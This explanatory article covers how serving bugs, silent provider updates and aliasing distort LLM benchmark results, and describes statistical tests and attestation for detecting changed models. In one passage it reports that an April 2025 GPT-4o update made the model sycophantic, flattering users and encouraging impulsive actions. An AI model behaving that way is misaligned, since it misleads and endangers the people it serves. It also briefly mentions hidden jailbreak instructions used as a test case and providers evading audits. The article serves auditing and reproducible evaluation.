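Serving faults are especially likely to bias a comparison that includes a new model. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. New releases often have serving bugs that providers fix over time, but benchmarking organisations want to publish results as soon as possible.

Suppose a new model would answer 80% of questions correctly and an older one 77%. The provider randomly fails to answer 8% of requests to the new model and 1% of requests to the old one, and the evaluator counts these as wrong. The new model then scores 73.6% and the old one 76.2%, so the new model appears 2.6 points worse although it is 3 points better. More runs would narrow the error bars but would not correct this bias.

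If evaluators test each model only in its first week, the latest point on a graph of progress will tend to be too low. A later retest may look like an improvement in the model when only the service has improved. Similarly, an evaluator who compares an open model served by a faulty third party with a closed model served by its developer will underestimate the open one.

### Checks before trusting a run

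The most useful precaution is to save more than the final answers. For each request, evaluators should record the time, settings, raw reply, any error code, number of output tokens and the reason the reply ended. Pape and colleagues add that evaluators who run a model themselves should report the engine version, precision, hardware and template handling. Those who use an aggregator should record which provider answered each request and whether the aggregator switched providers after a failure.

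The evaluator can then count errors, empty replies and truncated replies separately for each model. If one model has many more than the other, the evaluator should fix the cause and repeat the affected requests before comparing scores. Searching transcripts for the harness's error messages would have caught the false zeros in Tang and Zheng's experiment.

A short trial can show whether settings reach the model. Raising the reasoning effort should usually increase the number of reasoning tokens, and a prompt that needs a long reply will reveal a hidden output limit. If the model needs its earlier reasoning during an agent test, the evaluator should check that a later request still contains it.

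Evaluators can check a third-party provider by running a sample of questions through the developer's own API and comparing the scores. Epoch AI warns that this API often has weaker data security, so evaluators may not want to send it private test questions. Where possible, it also helps to alternate requests between the models being compared, so that a temporary fault is less likely to affect only one of them, and to repeat part of the test on another day.

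Some faults become known only after a study is finished. Anthropic published its first postmortem 43 days after the routing bug began. Researchers who had recorded the platform and time of each request could identify which Sonnet 4 results might have been affected and rerun them.

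## Model updates under an unchanged name

Anthropic's misrouted requests and Ollama's stray start tokens were accidents. Providers also change their services on purpose, to make a model faster, safer or more pleasant to use, often without renaming the endpoint. If a study runs for several weeks, such an improvement can distort its results as badly as a bug.

### What can change behind a name

A provider can update each part of its serving stack separately. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also count document retrieval and sampling settings among the parts that can change under a fixed name. Providers have recently changed several of these parts without renaming the model:

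- The weights change when a provider trains the model further. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new training.
- A provider can edit the system prompt in minutes. OpenAI did this to GPT-4o late one Sunday night to make it less flattering.
- Filters can differ between two services that offer the same model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, note that Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering by default to OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not.
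- Routing can send a request to a different model. The hosting company Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.
- Inference software can change while the weights stay the same. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced that GPT-5.2 would run about 40% faster on an improved inference stack.
- The software that prepares inputs can change too. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations.

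The updates in OpenAI's two changelog entries were not silent, because customers could read about them and act. But anyone who tested GPT-6 Sol on images in its first three days has a score for a version that has since been replaced under the same name.

### Aliases and snapshots in practice

OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". The model behind an alias, however, is meant to change. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT, and the company updated it four times between 28 May and 7 October 2026. Its definition also changed, from ChatGPT's latest "Instant" model in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers by August. Google has a Gemini alias that switches automatically whenever a new stable version comes out. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

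A model name's form doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic's model names have no dates from the 4.6 generation onward. Abraham and Bucknall explain the new format correctly in one passage but use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in another.

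A snapshot protects researchers against retraining but not against most of the other changes in the list above. Anthropic, for example, promises that the weights behind a model name will not change. But it may still update the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documentation of nine developers. All nine offered some kind of versioned name, but only five documented names that customers could pin to a fixed snapshot. Only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept a changelog, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in it. Researchers who used an alias therefore often can't find out which model they tested unless they recorded it at the time.

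### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of changing behaviour is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In one task, the models were prompted to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

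GPT-4's replies also shrank from an average of 638 characters to about four. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning and simply answered yes or no. Chen and colleagues asked the same questions without the step-by-step instruction and got these results:

| Snapshot | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
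| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

A researcher studying chain-of-thought prompting on this task would have concluded in March that it helped GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5, and reached the opposite conclusion in June.

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a loss of capability. A model gets most of its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can change how it responds to a particular prompt.

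They also found that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers in the first version of the paper were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and accuracy had fallen because the model's default answer had changed. They added that the June version had lost marks in a programming test for putting text around its code, even when the code was correct.

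The figures above come from the revised version of Chen and colleagues' paper, which added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still dropped, but this only partly answers the objection. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5. A program that called a number composite if it ended in 5 or an even digit, and prime otherwise, would score about 84% on such a set, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites had no factor below 30, which rules out this shortcut. However, Chen and colleagues read eight of the March replies closely and found the reasoning mostly sound, with the correct conclusion in seven.

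The June version also did badly on a second task. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, which involves repeatedly adding up the squares of digits. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and again it had stopped showing its working. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back, so neither task shows that the model had lost an ability.

But a change in behaviour without a change in capability still affects a study that uses a fixed prompt, because its results depend on how the model responds to that prompt. Those responses had changed drastically in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about products and reproducible research.

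Changes this large are probably unusual. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT every month on questions from 21 benchmarks, with some daily tests, instead of comparing two fixed versions. According to Chen and colleagues, its results on common benchmarks shifted only slightly, mostly by less than 5%. A shift of a few points could still reverse many comparisons in AI papers.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The 2023 study compared two snapshots that anyone could request by date. ChatGPT users could not choose between the old and new versions when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

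OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A study that used ChatGPT from 23 to 30 April would have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. If the researchers had checked for drift by repeating some questions at the start and end of that week, they would have seen no change.

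OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. Its pre-release tests had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. General benchmark scores might therefore have stayed the same while results on flattery or emotional support changed sharply.

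Whether the update affected a study also depends on how the researchers accessed the model. Ristea and Mavroudis say that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of GPT-4o's persona and reasoning. This is too broad, since OpenAI describes the update as a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the API name gpt-4o pointed to a snapshot from August 2024, while chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version in ChatGPT. Researchers who used the API name gpt-4o were therefore probably unaffected.

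OpenAI has since announced at least some updates of this kind. In May 2026, its *Model Release Notes* described a change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. The name stayed the same, but researchers could see the date of the change and rerun their tests.

### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

OpenAI's older API returns a field called system_fingerprint with each reply. OpenAI says the field represents the backend configuration and that developers can use it to notice changes. When it introduced the field, OpenAI (2023) told developers to expect configuration changes a few times a year.

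Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint field could identify a fixed system. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests, with the same prompt and seed and a temperature of zero. All requests came from one account at a stable internet address, so differences in the fingerprint should reflect something on OpenAI's side.

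| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated snapshots were hardly more stable than the aliases. Even the most stable snapshot had 37 different fingerprints in two months, and its most common fingerprint appeared in fewer than one in five replies. Stopping an experiment whenever the fingerprint changed would therefore have been impractical.

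A new fingerprint may reflect different hardware, a new software build or another group of servers, and the replies may be no different, so these numbers do not mean that OpenAI retrained gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 more than 160 times. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what goes into a fingerprint. Some of the variation comes from rotation among configurations that are running at the same time. A developer had noticed this earlier and reported in a post on OpenAI's forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, that four calls to one GPT-3.5 snapshot had returned two fingerprints, one of them three times.

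The overlap between names suggests that the fingerprints carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, as one would expect if the alias pointed to the August snapshot. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 values with its dated snapshot, but it also had 67 that never appeared under the dated name, so perhaps some of its traffic reached other servers.

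A stable fingerprint wouldn't have proved that the model was unchanged either. OpenAI warns that replies can occasionally differ even when the fingerprint, seed and settings match. It now lists the fingerprint field as deprecated and leaves it out of the newer Responses API. Outsiders will usually have to test a model's behaviour to find out whether it has changed.

### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis use the fingerprints to support a more general argument that a model name often doesn't identify which version of the system a claim refers to. Vulnerability reports for ordinary software name the affected versions, so anyone can check whether they are running one of them.

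Their definition has three parts. An identifier *i* is a name such as gpt-4o, and a resolution *r* is the process that leads from the name to a particular system configuration. The context *C* is the range of times, places and users for which someone wants to rely on the claim. The name is stable in *C* if *r* always leads from *i* to the same configuration. A claim about the system is bound if the name is stable in *C* and still leads to a system, and otherwise the claim is unbound.

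Suppose a team reports that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the provider retrains the model a month later without renaming it. The claim may have been true of the model the team tested, but someone who now sends requests to the same name can't check it, because they reach a different model. People may go on citing the claim for a year, even though the name no longer identifies the model that was tested.

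Silent model updates make failed replications hard to interpret. If a second team gets a different refusal rate, the first team may have made a mistake, the two teams may have used different methods, or the provider may have changed the model. With a downloadable model, the second team can rule out a model change by running the same weights.

Regulators also have difficulty identifying model versions. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in several jurisdictions took action. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

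The fingerprint study supports this argument less strongly than Ristea and Mavroudis suggest. They call a name unstable when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, and they conclude that none of the six names was stable enough. But a count of fingerprints can't show whether the differences were material, and later in the paper they describe the variation as noise that a test for changed models has to tolerate. The study does establish that the provider's own label is of little use for tying a claim to a particular configuration.

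### Tracing a safety evaluation to the system in use

Two audits in 2026 examined whether an outsider could connect developers' long safety reports about their models to the systems that customers use.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (ICML 2026) reviews the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 met the paper's full criterion for a chain of custody. To trace a result, readers need to know which version the developer evaluated, which version the API is serving, and which changes would lead to a new evaluation. The providers did not consistently publish this information.

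The paper also includes four small tests of deployed systems, which examined safety replies that redirect the user without refusing, differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and repeated deterministic requests over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four. The paper acknowledges that the 30-day test can't show why responses changed, because the providers do not publicly tie the running system to a particular version. Ordinary numerical variation at temperature zero could also have caused the changes, so the test is not evidence that a provider updated its model during the month.

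In Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named an evaluated snapshot that customers could request through the API. Even Anthropic's results were only partly tied to that snapshot, because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one in the report.

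OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the company's API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not specify which API snapshot produced the results, so a reader may make a sensible guess but can't verify it.

One person scored all nine developers, and a co-author then audited the evidence but did not score them independently. This matters more for the overall rankings than for the claim that no developer offers such a link, because a single counterexample would have disproved that claim and Abraham and Bucknall looked specifically for one.

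One hosting company, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the deployment is identical bit for bit. Offering this check is easier for a company that hosts open models than for a developer with secret weights and its own filters and routing. Developers of closed models could provide evidence through cryptographic attestation, in which secure hardware signs a record of what it ran.

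Outsiders who want to check for themselves may also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restricted benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses against building competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking.

### Announced changes between versions

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change when developers openly release a new version of a model. They tested three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias and safety.

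Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points, up or down, from one generation to the next. If the models had not changed, chance would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. Scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons, so a newer version was almost as likely to do worse as better. Qwen's score on a test of social bias rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then dropped to 43.0%.

Some of these changes may come from the measurement. Fan and colleagues limited every reply to 64 tokens. One of their three prompts asked for reasoning, and for that prompt they took the last option letter in the reply as the answer. A model generation that reasons at greater length could score lower because the limit could cut off its reply before the final answer. Some generations also differed in size, and all the models had at most 12 billion parameters.

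Providers announced these changes, so the study doesn't measure how often they make silent ones or how large those are. Researchers can still download and compare both Qwen versions to find out why the score fell. But if an alias moves to a new generation halfway through a study, the data may contain a change as large as those reported here.

### When drift looks like an effect

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new prompt improves accuracy. It runs the old prompt (arm A) in week one and the new prompt (arm B) in week three, with 2,000 questions in each arm. The new prompt makes no difference, but between the two weeks the provider updates the model, which raises accuracy on these questions from 80% to 83%.

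The standard error of the difference between the two arms is about

√(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or 1.26 points. The expected gap of 3 points is 2.4 standard errors, which most journals would accept as a significant result (*p* ≈ 0.02). The team would publish a benefit that came entirely from the model update.

The observed gap varies by chance, so this will not happen every time. With a threshold of 5%, the team would find a significant difference in about two out of three such studies, instead of the usual one in 20. A larger sample makes this false result more likely. With 8,000 questions per arm, the standard error falls to 0.63 points and the false result becomes almost certain.

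The solution is to interleave the arms. The team combines the requests from both arms into a single random order and sends half of them in week one and half in week three. Each prompt then gets about 1,000 answers from the old model and 1,000 from the new one:

| Design | Arm A | Arm B | Expected gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in week one, B in week three | 80.0% | 83.0% | 3.0 points |
| Arms interleaved in both weeks | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0 |

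The drift still happens, but it shifts both arms by 1.5 points and cancels out of the comparison. The team doesn't need to know when the update happened or whether it made the model better or worse. If both prompts use the same questions, the team can also send the two versions of each question one after the other, in random order, and compare them question by question, which usually makes the estimate more precise.

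Since both arms ran in both weeks, the team can also detect the drift by pooling the two arms and comparing 2,000 answers from week one with 2,000 from week three. In the original design, the week and the prompt changed together, so no analysis could separate their effects.

### What interleaving cannot fix

Interleaving works when an update affects both arms equally, but the 2023 results for GPT-4 show that this condition can fail. An instruction to think step by step added 24.4 points with the March version and 0.1 points with the June version. If an alias had moved from the March version to the June version halfway through an interleaved test of that instruction, the study would have reported an average benefit of about 12 points, which neither version had. The team could discover the problem by estimating the effect separately for each week, but each estimate would have only half as much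 data.

Comparisons between models from different providers have a similar weakness. If OpenAI updates its model in week two and Google does not, only one arm changes, however carefully the researchers interleave the requests. Interleaving still protects against problems that affect both arms, such as a fault in the researchers' own network. For updates, the most they can do is use snapshots, finish quickly and report the dates.

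Requests for both arms also need to use the same account and settings. Providers sometimes release an update to a few customers first, or apply different rules in different regions. If each arm has its own account, one could receive the new version for the whole study while the other keeps the old one, even if the order of the requests is mixed.

Absolute scores remain a problem even when the comparison is fair. In the example, both arms score 81.5%, which is an average of the old model's 80% accuracy and the new model's 83%. That average depends on how much of the study ran on each model.

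A team also cannot interleave its new runs with a baseline from last year. Many papers take the baseline score from an earlier publication and run only their own method, which is like running one arm in week one and the other in week three, but with a much longer gap. Researchers should rerun the baseline alongside the new method. If the provider has retired the old snapshot, another company may still host it. For example, Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it from its own API. But the second host may use different filters or inference software, so researchers would need to rerun both arms there.

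## Statistical tests that detect a changed model

Interleaving protects a comparison from many updates, but researchers may still not know whether an update happened. OpenAI's fingerprint field isn't conclusive, because it keeps changing even under dated snapshots. Researchers can instead send the endpoint the same prompts at different times and test statistically whether its replies have changed.

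### The null hypothesis and two kinds of error

Let *P* be the distribution of an endpoint's replies to some fixed prompts at the start of a study, and *Q* the distribution today. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint still serves the same model, so *P* = *Q*. Researchers have only samples from each distribution, so they measure the difference between the samples and calculate the *p*-value, which is how often a difference at least that large would occur if the model had not changed.

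A false alarm occurs when the test rejects the null although nothing has changed. Researchers choose the false alarm rate, usually 5% or 1%. The opposite error is a missed change, and a test's power is its probability of detecting a change of a given kind. Sending more requests raises both the power and the cost. Running a one-dollar test every hour would cost $8,760 a year.

Identical requests can get different replies, even at temperature zero, and the log probabilities behind those replies vary too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probability of each possible next token fluctuated around its average. Checking for an exact match with a saved reply or saved log probabilities would be simpler than a statistical test, but it would produce constant false alarms.

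### Comparing samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from a reference and from the endpoint. The reference can be the same endpoint last month, or published weights that the auditor runs on trusted hardware. They measure the distance between the two samples with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

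Here *p* and *p*′ are two replies from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all pairs. The function *k*, called a kernel, measures how similar two replies are. For *k*, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The formula adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If the same model wrote both samples, replies are as similar between the samples as within them, and the MMD is about zero.

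In an invented example, two 50-token replies match at an average of 12 positions when both come from the old sample, 14 when both come from the new one, and 11 when one comes from each. The MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the auditor pools the replies, relabels them "old" and "new" at random, and recalculates the MMD, repeating this 1,000 times. If three of the shuffles give an MMD of 4 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003.

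Other kernels are possible. A kernel that compares only whether replies are correct would miss any change that left accuracy the same. One that counts only identical replies would need huge samples, because long replies rarely repeat.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 25 prompts that each asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With about ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% against versions that were quantised or watermarked (slightly biased in word choice so that their text can be traced). Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

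In summer 2024 they audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

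Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply per prompt from the endpoint, but they also need a trusted local copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, they generate 100 replies locally, request one from the endpoint, and use the local copy to score all 101. They rank each token in a reply against every other possible token at that position, giving rank 1 to the one with the highest probability under the local model. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so replies with less probable tokens score higher.

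The test records where the endpoint's reply falls among the local ones, as a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, and the 100 values of *r* should spread evenly. If the endpoint serves a model that makes odder choices, they will bunch towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub>]²

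where *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th smallest of the *n* values. The formula compares each sorted value with the place it would have in a perfectly even spread.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from the altered model from zero to one and averaged each test's power over that range. For versions quantised to 4 bits, their rank test had an average power of 0.39 to 0.64 on three small models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both tests stayed below 0.1, barely above their false-alarm rate. Hidden jailbreak instructions were easier to detect, and the rank test's power averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

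On live services, the rank test detected a difference in nearly every trial for Llama-3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita. MMD also flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face in every trial, but only because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

The rank test uses ordinary user prompts, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise it as an audit. But outsiders cannot use it on a closed model such as Claude, because they cannot run a reference copy.

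### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

Text is a wasteful way to observe a model, because each token reveals only which option the software picked. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", request one token of output, and repeat this several times in each of two periods. For each token *i*, they average its log probability in the first period, *a*<sub>i</sub>, and in the second, *b*<sub>i</sub>. The statistic is the average absolute difference over all *n* tokens:

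*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|

If three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.60 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.62, −1.45 and −3.30 in the second, *S* would be (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.30)/3 = 0.19. If a token is missing from a returned list, they give it the lowest value on that list. They again get the *p*-value by shuffling the labels.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions were fine-tuned for between one and 512 steps, others had some weights deleted, and others had random noise added to their weights. They applied TinyChange to five models with up to eight billion parameters and compared their method with MMD and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU.

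The measure of success in the table is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a comparison of the original model with an altered one scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The cost is for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
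| MMD on text samples | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

The intervals for the algebra test and the log-probability method overlap, so the advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. The log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. It also reliably detected when about 0.1% of a model's weights had been deleted, whereas MMD did so only when half had been deleted. All three methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

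Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, at a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a six-week study of one endpoint has roughly a one in ten chance of encountering one. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but OpenAI's fingerprints changed constantly in a later period, so most of those changes may have little effect on the first token. No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

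Most endpoints do not support this method. Of 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered a test request, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Endpoints that return only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, presents a test that uses few tokens and needs only the model's text output. The test relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most probable next token. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, and a small change to the model rarely alters it. With a border input, the first token varies between requests, but even a tiny change to the model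 can break the tie, after which the endpoint returns only one of the tied tokens.

Their mathematical analysis explains why low temperature helps. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the effect of a small change in the weights and the noise is the randomness of sampling. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero for a prompt with one leading token, but for a prompt with a tie for the top token, it grows without limit for almost every direction of change. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and variation between runs produce plenty of them in practice.

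In this method, called B3IT, the auditor first sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps some of those that give more than one answer. These are called border inputs. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. For each later check, the auditor sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference.

A single border input would cause too many false alarms. If *k* tokens are equally likely, and the auditor raises an alarm whenever a token appears in one sample but not in the other, the false-alarm probability is at most

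*k*(1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*n*₁</sup> + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*n*₂</sup>

for *n*₁ reference samples and *n*₂ new ones. With two tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, this is about 25%, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. Chauvin and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the old and new answers for each prompt and average it over the five.

On nine models in TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. MMD, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

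They found border inputs on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matched a changelog entry in which Together AI announced that it would send requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This is better confirmation than the 2025 study obtained, but the other seven changes were not confirmed as directly.

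### Which model, or the same model?

These methods can help identify which of several models an endpoint is serving, or detect whether a particular model has changed since last month. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the two tasks need different tests. A method for telling GPT from Claude should ignore small variations within each model, but those variations may be what someone checking for drift needs to find.

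LLMmap, an identification method, can tell apart 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. But an endpoint that such a classifier still identifies as GPT-4o may have been fine-tuned again. B3IT has the opposite limitation, because its alarm can follow either a change of chip or a complete replacement of the model and doesn't distinguish between them.

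The reference also determines what the auditor can conclude. To check whether an endpoint serves the intended model, the auditor needs trusted samples from that model. The auditor can detect a change using only the endpoint's earlier replies, but comparing later replies with those from the first day of a study would not reveal that the provider had been serving a badly quantised version all along.

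*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether companies that resell access to models have substituted a different model. The test repeatedly asks the endpoint to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colours and compares its choices with those from a trusted endpoint, because models differ in how often they choose each item. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It detected complete substitution at high rates across 240 pairings of 16 recent models. However, an endpoint serving the right model could also fail if its system prompt or sampling settings had been altered. Such a failure is a false positive for model substitution, although it correctly detects a change in the service.

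### What the tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that text-based tests did not reliably detect subtle substitutions. Their MMD test for quantised versions of smaller models had power below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, which is what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate achieves by chance. They also found large MMD distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, which they attributed to differences in inference software.

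This result is not directly comparable with the 77.4% power that Gao and colleagues reported, because the experiments differed. Gao and colleagues compared tokens and estimated the normal variation from many extra samples of the reference model. They acknowledge that power drops when an auditor can compare only characters, as is usual with commercial APIs. Zhu and colleagues compared characters with fewer samples, and also found that MMD had low power to detect 8-bit versions. An auditor should therefore not count on 77% power for a live endpoint. The cheaper methods of Chauvin and colleagues are better at detecting small changes to all the weights, but their controlled tests used models with at most nine billion parameters, and no equivalent test exists for a leading commercial model.

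Intermittent faults are also hard to detect. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A daily check of 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one affected reply, and one odd reply would rarely set off an alarm.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts, so that other people can repeat the check, while keeping the rest private and changing them over time. If only the private prompts show a change, the provider may have adapted to the public ones.

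A real change in a model may not matter to a study. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between MMD and differences in accuracy on a programming test (*R*² = 0.39). One of the 37 changes detected in the 2025 monitoring study was probably a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text, because the probabilities stayed the same.

Conversely, a model change can affect a study's results without the monitor detecting it. A new filter on medical questions might leave the reply to "x" unchanged, and a change that only shortens long replies might not affect the first token. The probes should therefore include some of the study's own tasks. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes.

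### Attestation

All these tests infer what a provider is running from its outputs, but attestation is more direct. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program and can prove what it loaded. At startup, the environment records a hash of the weights and serving configuration and ties it to a signing key, which it then uses to sign each reply. A researcher can check the signatures to confirm that replies from week one and week six came from the same model and configuration, without seeing the weights.

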